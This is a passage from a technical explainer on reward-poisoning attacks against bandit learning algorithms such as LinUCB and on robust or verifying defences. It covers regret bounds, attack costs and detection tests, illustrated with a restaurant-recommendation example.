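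If the estimate is −0.02, the owner goes ahead with φ = (0, −0.02) and reports ratings of about −0.04 for A and B. But C's genuine ratings average 0.02, which makes formality look attractive and sends LinUCB back to A and B. Their false ratings then make formality look unattractive again. A rough calculation that ignores noise and exploration bonuses suggests that LinUCB ends up choosing A or B in about 20% of rounds. The owner changes each of those ratings by about 1, so the total cost is about 200,000 over a million rounds and grows in proportion to T. The published algorithm has no later check that would stop him.

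The opposite mistake does less harm to the attacker. If C's mean is −0.02 and the estimate comes out positive, he gives up on an environment he could have attacked, and loses only the attack cost of the first stage.

Wang and colleagues prove that the test is correct with probability at least 1 − δ once T₁ is large enough. The required T₁ depends on ε*, which the attacker does not know beforehand. If ε* is 0.02, then with this noise he would need about 10,000 genuine ratings for ε* to be two standard errors from zero.

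### How long the first stage should last

A longer first stage gives a better estimate of m but leaves more false data behind. Both affect how often LinUCB picks other arms in the second stage.

The compensation applies only to the target arm. LinUCB also picked the other arms about √T₁ times in the first stage, and those rewards still follow θ₀ instead of φ. The proof multiplies the total mismatch in these rewards by √T, which adds √(T × T₁) to LinUCB's regret.

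The estimation error has a different effect. The target's genuine rewards differ from the mean that φ gives it by about 1/√T₁, and the attacker leaves this difference in place in every round. Over T rounds it adds T/√T₁ to the regret. Ignoring logarithms and the dimension d, the number of choices of other arms is therefore at most of order

(√T + √(T × T₁) + T/√T₁) / ε*,

and the attack cost is of the same order plus T₁. The second and third terms are equal when T₁ = √T, and each is then T^(3/4). At a million rounds, T₁ is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

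With ten features, the omitted factors multiply the 32,000 by more than a hundred, even if ε* and the theorem's unstated constant are both 1. The resulting bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing at that horizon. It drops below T only at around a trillion rounds.

For a fixed environment, however, the true cost probably grows more slowly than T^(3/4). The proof divides a worst-case regret by ε*, the same step that made the square-root bound for ordinary bandits so loose. The following rough count is not in the paper. LinUCB picks a non-target arm x only while √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is at least of order ε*/W, where W is √T₁ + √(T/T₁). The sum of xᵀV⁻¹x over all rounds is at most of order d log T, so LinUCB can make at most W²/ε*² such choices, up to factors of d and log T. Since W² is of order T₁ + T/T₁, the best T₁ is still √T, but the cost is of order √T/ε*². This is below T^(3/4)/ε* whenever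 ε* exceeds T^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 at a million rounds.

### Why the robust learner costs more

Wang and colleagues also attack Robust Phase Elimination, a linear bandit learner that Bogunovic and colleagues designed in 2021 to tolerate altered rewards. Altering its rewards by a total of S adds a term of order S² to its regret. The attacker does not need to compensate for the false data from the first stage, because the learner's tolerance eventually overcomes it. But all T₁ rewards from that stage now count as altered, so the bound has a T₁² term instead of √(T × T₁).

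The table compares the terms at a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms, d and ε*.

| First stage T₁ | From the estimation error, either learner | From first-stage rewards, LinUCB | From first-stage rewards, Robust Phase Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 251 | 63,000 | 16,000 | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

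Against the robust learner, T₁² equals T/√T₁ when T₁ = T^(2/5), or about 251. The cost is then of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000. The robust learner allows for false rewards, so it needs more evidence to rule out an arm and takes longer to settle on the target after the switch to φ.

The attacker also has to know which learner he faces to choose the length of the first stage. With the length that suits LinUCB, the bound for Robust Phase Elimination is a million, which is no guarantee. If he isn't sure, he should choose the shorter stage, T₁ = 251, because the LinUCB bound is also of order T^(4/5) there.

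The attack does not contradict the robustness guarantee, which covers only alterations that grow more slowly than √T. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000, far below the attack's 63,000. Both attack costs are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues leave the smallest possible cost as an open problem, so the theory alone doesn't prove that the robust learner has a higher attack cost.

They also conclude that plain LinUCB keeps its regret sublinear under any alteration smaller than order √T. This can't be right in general, because when every arm has a feature of its own, LinUCB behaves like UCB, which Zuo's attack steers at a cost of order √(log T). The lemma behind the claim bounds the error in LinUCB's estimates, but LinUCB's exploration bonus is not wide enough to cover that error, so it may abandon a good arm whose estimate is too low. The two-stage attack appears to avoid this problem, because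 the arm that LinUCB must not abandon there is the target, which already has about T₁ ratings when the second stage begins.

### Experiments on attackable instances

Wang and colleagues tested the oracle and two-stage attacks on LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination. Each of the 10 runs had 30 arms with 10 features each, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10,000 rounds. They drew the feature vectors and θ at random, scaled them to length 1, and redrew the instance until the program classified it as attackable.

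Both attacks made both learners pick the target in most rounds. Against each learner, the two-stage attack had a higher cost than the oracle attack. Its cost rose almost linearly during the first stage, when the attacker changes every reward, and much more slowly afterwards. Robust Phase Elimination had a higher attack cost than LinUCB and picked the target less often, consistent with the order of the two bounds.

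The redrawing removed every robust instance, so the experiments can't show whether the test recognises one or whether LinUCB resists attack in one. The redrawing probably removed many. With vectors of equal length, every target with a positive mean is attackable. For a target with a negative mean, a standard formula for random points shows that some weighted average of the other 29 arms lies on the target's line in about 98% of random draws, which makes ε* negative and the instance robust. If Wang and colleagues chose the target at random, about half of their draws were robust.

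A single horizon also can't confirm a growth rate such as T^(3/4). The noise was low, so just 100 genuine rewards would give the attacker a standard error of 0.01. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who extend the attack to problems where choices affect later situations, did include robust instances in their experiments.

### Detection and unknown learners

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could detect the switch between the two stages, because the rewards come from different distributions. They leave open whether an attacker can steer a learner that checks for such changes. The attacker could avoid the switch by using one false parameter throughout, but would have to guess a valid φ at the start, and almost no φ is valid in the variant with B at (−0.9, 0).

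The target's own ratings reveal this attack, whereas most attacks on separate arms don't change the target's ratings. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes a test that flags an arm when its running averages differ by more than noise can explain. In the example with A and C, C's average jumps from −1.58 to about 1 in the compensation round. With a noise level of 1, the test allows an error of about 0.2 on each average, so it would flag C immediately. The paper studies only separate arms, and finds that an attacker can sometimes avoid detection in that setting.

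The other limitation is that no single attack is known to work on every no-regret learner in an attackable linear environment when the attacker doesn't know θ. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question whether one exists. For bandits with separate arms, the attacks by Liu and Shroff and by Ma and Zhou each cover a class of learners.

An ordinary regret guarantee assumes that one parameter generates all the rewards, so it is not enough for the two-stage attack, which switches between θ₀ and φ. A guarantee that allowed the parameter to change over time would cover the switch, since the target is the best arm under both parameters. It would still not cover the small mismatch between the target's genuine rewards and φ, and the effect of that mismatch depends on the learner.

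Part of the mismatch is avoidable, because the published attack ignores the nearly T additional genuine rewards that the attacker sees from the target in the second stage. Wang and colleagues suggest an attack with many stages, each longer than the last. It might cost less and would not require the attacker to know T, but they have not analysed it.

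## How a learner can raise the price of an attack

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, prove that a bandit learner can tolerate a good deal of tampering with its rewards. Jun and colleagues showed in the same year that changing the rewards by a total of order log T is enough to steer UCB and epsilon-greedy. Both results are correct despite the apparent contradiction, because the adversary has different powers in the two papers.

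### Changing rewards before or after the choice

In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first fixes a probability for each arm. The environment then draws a reward for every arm. The adversary sees the probabilities and rewards, and may change any reward to another value between 0 and 1. The learner draws its arm only after these changes. The cost of a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm.

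An attacker in the standard model sees which arm the learner has chosen before changing any reward, so it only needs to change the reward of that arm. This can greatly lower the cost of an attack when the learner chooses at random. Suppose the better of two arms has a mean reward of 0.9, and the learner picks it with probability 1% in each of a million rounds. A corrupting adversary, which acts before the choice is made, must change that arm's reward in every round to make it always 0. This costs 0.9 a round on average, or about 900,000 in total, although only about 10,000 of the false rewards reach the learner. The attacker changes only those 10,000, at a cost of about 9,000.

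Lykouris and colleagues base their defence on this dilution. Their learner runs several copies of an elimination algorithm, called layers, and randomly chooses which one acts in each round. A layer that acts with probability p receives a share p of the corruption on average. If the total corruption is 1,000, a layer that acts with probability 1/1,000 receives about 1. The layers that act rarely are therefore reliable, and when one of them rules out an arm, the layers that act more often drop it too.

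This learner's regret grows in proportion to the corruption C times log T. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced that product with a sum. Its learner, BARBAR, works in epochs and never removes an arm for good. It picks each arm with a probability proportional to 1/(estimated gap)² and re-estimates the gaps from the latest epoch's rewards alone, so an arm that looked bad because of false rewards can later be picked often again. Neither learner needs to know C. Some regret of order C is unavoidable, because the adversary can report 0 for every arm during the first C rounds, when the learner can only guess.

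Randomness does not protect a learner from an attacker who sees the draw. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang et al.) compares the two models. The table gives the paper's orders of regret, without logarithms in the last row.

| | Corruption | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the adversary acts | Before the learner draws its arm | After the learner draws its arm |
| Cost of a round | Largest change to any arm | Change to the chosen arm |
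| Regret, learner knows the budget | Σ log T / Δ_i + C | Σ log T / Δ_i + KC |
| Regret, learner does not know it | Σ 1/Δ_i + KC | √(KT) + KC² |

Which model fits depends on where the false rewards come from. Lykouris and colleagues' paper gives the example of click fraud, in which a bot makes searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then doesn't click on it. The bot sees the advertisement before deciding whether to click, so it resembles the stronger attacker in the rounds it controls. But it can't change real users' clicks, so it is weaker than either model assumes.

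### Allowing for a known budget

An attacker with a total budget of C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. A learner that knows C can add this amount to its margin of error. Lykouris and colleagues proposed such a learner for corruption, and Wang and colleagues proved that it also works against attackers. It tries all remaining arms equally often and computes for each a confidence radius of

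√(log(2/δ) / N) + C/N.

The learner drops an arm when its average is more than two radii below the highest average. If the attacker stays within C, then with high probability every true mean lies within one radius of its arm's reported average, so the learner never drops the best arm.

The learner is certain to eliminate an arm with gap Δ once the radius is at most Δ/4. This holds when each of the radius's two terms is at most Δ/8, which takes about 64 log(2/δ)/Δ² tries for the first term and 8C/Δ for the second. Each try loses Δ, so the arm adds at most about 64 log(2/δ)/Δ + 8C to the regret. The second part of this bound does not depend on the gap. Earlier analysis had C/Δ there, and Wang and colleagues improved it to C per arm, or KC in total.

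This caution lowers the learner's total reward even when nobody attacks. The next table is calculated directly for two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5 over a million rounds, ignoring noise and taking δ = K/T. The last column gives the smallest total change to the rewards that makes the learner drop the better arm, if the attacker reports 0 for that arm and 1 for the other.

| Budget C that the learner allows for | Regret without an attack | Change needed to defeat the learner |
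|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 80 |
| 100 | 450 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 21,700 | 29,500 |

For large C, each extra unit of allowance adds about 2 to the learner's regret when there is no attack and about 2.8 to the attacker's cost. With nine inferior arms instead of one, that regret would be about nine times as high, while the attacker's cost would be about the same.

No learner can avoid the factor K. Suppose one arm out of K always gives 1 and the others always give 0, and the attacker reports 0 whenever the learner picks the good arm, until his budget of C runs out. The learner sees only zeros until it has tried the good arm more than C times. In the first KC/2 rounds it can try at most half of the arms more than C times, so if the good arm is one of the others, the learner loses at least KC/2 − C in reward. With ten arms and a budget of 100, that is 400. A corrupting adversary,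 by contrast, would have to lower the good arm's reward in every round, so the same budget would run out after 100 rounds.

Wang and colleagues also add stopping rules, which determine when the learner stops trying to separate nearly equal arms. The best resulting bound is of order √(KT log T) + KC, whatever the gaps between arms. After the learner has tried each arm T/K times, the radius is about √(K log T / T) + KC/T, so any arm it is still considering is worse than the best by at most a few times that amount. Even if the learner picked such an arm in all T rounds, it would lose about √(KT log T) + KC.

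### When the budget is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget must choose in advance how much regret to accept, and that choice limits its robustness. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a learner guarantees regret of at most R without an attack, where R is at most T/16, then there is a two-armed problem on which a budget of 2R forces linear regret. The attacker makes that problem look like one the learner handles well, as in the general argument from regret to attack cost. To avoid linear regret on every problem under a budget of C, a learner must therefore accept a no-attack regret guarantee worse than C/2.

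The theorem also explains why BARBAR loses its protection against the stronger attacker. Its regret without corruption is of order log² T, so on some problem an attacker needs a budget of only that order, about 190 at a million rounds. More generally, no learner can have regret of order log T plus a power of C against attackers.

Wang and colleagues give two learners for an unknown budget. The first plays in phases, each with its own assumed budget, and has regret of order √(KT) + KC². The second runs about log₂ T copies of the known-budget learner, each with a different assumed budget, and uses a selection algorithm to decide which copy acts. The second learner's regret is of order √(KC) T^(2/3) or KC√T, depending on the selection algorithm.

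The C² in the first bound comes partly from the form of the bound. If a learner has regret of order √T, an attacker with a budget of order √T can make it fail on some problem. So if the learner's bound is √T plus a power of C, that second term must be of order T when C is √T, which requires an exponent of at least 2. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that in a bound of the form T^α + C^β, β must be at least 1/α.

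The damage does not have to grow as C² for smaller budgets, however. A designer who doesn't know C can run the known-budget learner with an assumed budget of √T. Its guarantee is then of order √T, up to logarithms and factors of K, for every actual budget up to √T. The table compares the orders at a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or K.

| Actual budget C | Learner knows C | Learner assumes 1,000 | √T + C² | √C × T^(2/3) |
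|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | no guarantee | 316,000 |
| 5,000 | 6,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 707,000 |

A learner that assumes a budget of 10,000 would have a regret bound of about 11,000 in every row of the table, which is close to or better than the bound in the last column. By these bounds, learners that adapt to an unknown budget do little better than one that assumes a fixed budget. Their advantage is mostly that their bounds depend less on K when there is no attack. The actual regret may differ from the bounds. In experiments, Wang and colleagues let an attacker use the method of Jun and colleagues until his budget ran out, and their learners had lower regret than earlier ones in most cases, especially when the budget was large.

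### Robust learners for linear bandits

Robust Phased Elimination, the linear learner by Bogunovic and colleagues that others call Robust Phase Elimination, works in epochs that double in length. In each epoch it does the following:

1. It selects a small set of arms whose feature vectors together cover all directions well, and tries each of them at least a minimum number of times.
2. It averages the rewards of each arm and estimates the shared parameter from the averages, using only the current epoch.
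3. It drops the arms that look worse than the best one by more than a threshold, which it widens to allow for the attacker's budget.

The learner pulls each selected arm many times, so an attacker cannot move that arm's estimate far by altering a few rewards. False rewards from earlier epochs also have no influence on later epochs.

If the learner knows C, its regret is of order

√(dT log(k/δ)) + C d^(3/2) log T,

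up to smaller factors, where d is the number of features and k the number of arms. Some dependence of order Cd is unavoidable. With ten features and a million rounds, C d^(3/2) log T is about 437 for each unit of the budget, even if the hidden constant is 1. A budget of 1,000 would therefore use up nearly half of the horizon.

If the learner doesn't know C, it begins with wide thresholds and narrows them from epoch to epoch. It may then drop the best arm, but with high probability only while another good arm remains. This adds a term of order C². The theorem requires C to be at most

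√T / (4d (log log d + 18) log T).

With ten features, that is 0.1 at a million rounds and 48 at a trillion. Bogunovic and colleagues note that a larger extra term, C²d² log² T, removes the restriction, but at a million rounds that term exceeds the horizon once C is about 7. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence for the order of growth than for performance in any particular deployment.

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) keep LinUCB's exploration bonus and change the estimate instead. A single reward moves the estimate most when it comes from a direction the learner has barely explored, so a given amount of corruption has the most effect there. Their learner gives such rewards less weight. They prove that its regret matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the learner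 knows C, and also when C is 0.

A lower bound of this kind holds for some problem, not for all problems. In the three-restaurant example, the features make C hard to promote, so ordinary LinUCB resists any attack with a sublinear budget even without a defence. Adding a defence also does not make an attackable environment safe. In their paper on linear bandits, Wang and colleagues steer Robust Phase Elimination in such environments with a budget of order T^(4/5).

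In one setting, the learner is robust without extra exploration. Bogunovic and colleagues consider an app whose users differ so much that making the best-looking choice for each of them already produces varied data. A learner that always chooses this way then has near-optimal extra regret under attack, and it does not need to know C. However, the designer cannot control whether the users are diverse enough.

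Work on other bandit structures continues. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) covers learners that show each user a ranked list, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers linear bandits whose rewards need not follow a fixed parameter.

### Exploring at a constant rate

A designer can also give up on sublinear regret. Zuo instead measures the learner by its competitive ratio, its total expected reward divided by that of always picking the best arm. Every learner has some problem on which an attacker with a sublinear budget can cause linear regret, so no learner can guarantee a ratio of 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, though, a designer can get the guaranteed ratio as close to 1 as they like.

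The simplest of Zuo's two defences, the smoothed response, picks the arm with the best average, except that it picks each other arm with a fixed probability ρ = ε/K. For any budget that grows more slowly than T, the learner then collects at least

(1 − ε) × (reward of the best arm) − o(T)

with probability at least 1 − 1/T, once T is large enough. Every arm keeps receiving a fixed share of the rounds, so genuine rewards eventually outweigh any sublinear amount of false ones.

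In the restaurant app with ε = 0.1, each restaurant gets at least 33,000 random diners out of a million. To keep C on top, C's owner has to take 0.3 off A's rating and 0.2 off B's on each of those visits, for a total attack cost of about 17,000. Against UCB, the attack cost was about 182 with valid ratings. But even when nobody attacks, the app now loses about 13,000 in total rating to random choices, while UCB would lose a few hundred or a few thousand.

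Zuo tested the defence on two arms that gave 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed each 1 from the better arm to 0. In the simulations, more exploration identified the better arm sooner but lost more reward in the long run. The arms' averages imply that the budget lasts for about 2,000 tries of the better arm. The arm's observed average then needs another 1,300 unaltered rewards to climb above 0.2.

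| Probability ρ | Round of recovery | Regret under attack | Regret without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Not within 100,000 | 29,700 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 19,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,300 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 16,700 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

A designer who expects no attack would choose a small ρ, and one who is sure of an attack of this size would choose about 0.2. The o(T) term in the guarantee hides the recovery time, which grows in proportion to the budget divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the learner would need about 333,000 rounds to recover, so the guarantee is not useful at this horizon.

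Zuo's other defence, the quantal response, explores promising arms more than hopeless ones. It divides each arm's average by the highest average and picks the arm with a probability proportional to exp(λ × ratio), where λ = (2 log K)/ε. This wastes fewer rounds when no one has tampered with the averages, but it seems a poor choice at realistic horizons against an attacker who can push an average down to 0. With two arms and ε = 0.1, λ is 13.9, and the learner tries an arm with an average of 0 about once in a million rounds. The smoothed response with the same ε tries it once in 20 rounds. Both defences have the same guarantee for a sufficiently large T, but the quantal response needs a far larger T.

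### Checking some of the rewards

All of these learners rely on rewards that the attacker may have changed, so an attacker with a budget proportional to T can defeat them. Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay to see the true reward in rounds it chooses, for example through a secure channel or an audit. The app might check a diner's rating by asking him for a receipt and then phoning him.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with a probability of error of at most 1/T, it picks that arm for the rest of the run. False rewards after that have no effect because the learner no longer uses rewards. The expected regret is of order Σ log T/Δ_i, as without an attack, and the expected number of checks is of order Σ log T/Δ_i². Both hold however much the attacker alters the rewards. In the restaurant app, the formula gives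 about 1,400 checks for B and 150 for C. A needs about as many as B, so the total is roughly 3,000 out of a million diners, ignoring constants.

The learner must trust the checks completely, and the arms' true means must not change. If restaurant A hired a worse cook after the exploration, Secure-ETC would not detect the change. Secure-ETC may also still be exploring when the run ends, though this is unlikely. Rangi and colleagues therefore also give Secure-UCB, which mixes checked exploration with ordinary play and has guarantees of the same order. They prove that no learner can rely on substantially fewer checks, because with fewer than order log T, some attack pushes the regret above order log T.

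If the number of checks is fixed at N and the attacker's budget is unlimited, every learner has regret of at least order T√(K/N) on some problem. This is consistent with Secure-ETC's logarithmic number of checks, because the problem behind this bound has gaps too small for N checks to detect. With two arms and 10,000 checks, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.014, and a learner that misses it can have a regret of up to 14,000 over a million rounds. If one check counts as much as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3) on some problem.

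For learners with a limited number of checks, Rangi and colleagues combine verification with BARBAR. Their algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, uses its B checks on the first tries of each arm. In later epochs, it estimates each arm from the reported averages but keeps the estimate within a band around the checked average, however much the adversary changes the rewards. With 1,000 checks of an arm, the band at 95% confidence extends about 0.04 plus a sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap on each side.

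The regret against a corrupting adversary is then of order min(C, T/√B), up to logarithms and factors of K, so it no longer has to grow in proportion to C. Those factors are so large that, with ten arms and 95% confidence, the second term in the full bound exceeds T unless B is above 1.4 million, even if the hidden constant is 1. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for a learner that knows C and faces an attacker who sees its choices. They leave open the case where C is unknown.

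### Testing for rewards that shift

A learner can also look for signs of tampering in the rewards. The test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* flags an arm when two of its running averages differ by more than the sum of their confidence radii. If the rewards are genuine, this happens with probability at most δ over the whole run.

The test catches attackers who change their behaviour during the run. In the earlier two-arm example of Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, with σ = 0.1, the better arm's first reward is an unaltered 0.9, and the attacker lowers the second to −1.65. The arm's average falls by about 1.3, more than the 0.56 the test allows.

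The test also limits an attacker who arrives late. Suppose restaurant A already has 1,000 genuine ratings averaging 0.8, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The owner of C needs to bring the average below 0.5 by adding ratings of 0, but the test flags A after about 300 of them, when its average is still 0.61. The owner of B only needs to get it below 0.7, which takes about 143 ratings of 0, so his attack can pass the test at first. He then has to hold the average close to 0.7 while the allowance shrinks with every new rating.

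An attacker who is present from the start can pass a test that compares an arm's averages by changing its rewards consistently. Subtracting the same amount from every reward makes the arm look exactly like a worse one. So does always reporting 0, unless the learner has reason to think that an average of 0 is implausible. The attack that steers UCB with one large change also passes, because it leaves the better arm with a single reward and the learner has no second average to compare. A range check would stop that attack, but consistent attacks that keep ratings valid pass both tests, and their cost against UCB is still only of order log T.

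However, an attacker needs to know the mean rewards to make consistent changes, unless the rewards have a known lowest value. If he knows neither the means nor a lowest value, he has to choose the size of his change at the first reward and can't correct it later the way adaptive attacks do. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* finds that he can sometimes still get past the test.

A flag helps restore the learner's low regret only if the learner responds to it. Lykouris and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that test for rewards that don't fit fixed distributions and then switch to a method built for arbitrary sequences. Such methods are still vulnerable to an attacker who sees each choice, as Ma and Zhou showed with Exp3, but the attack cost is higher than against UCB. A learner could also start checking rewards only when a test raises an alarm. This would require fewer checks, but it wouldn't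 protect against an attacker whose false rewards never look unusual.
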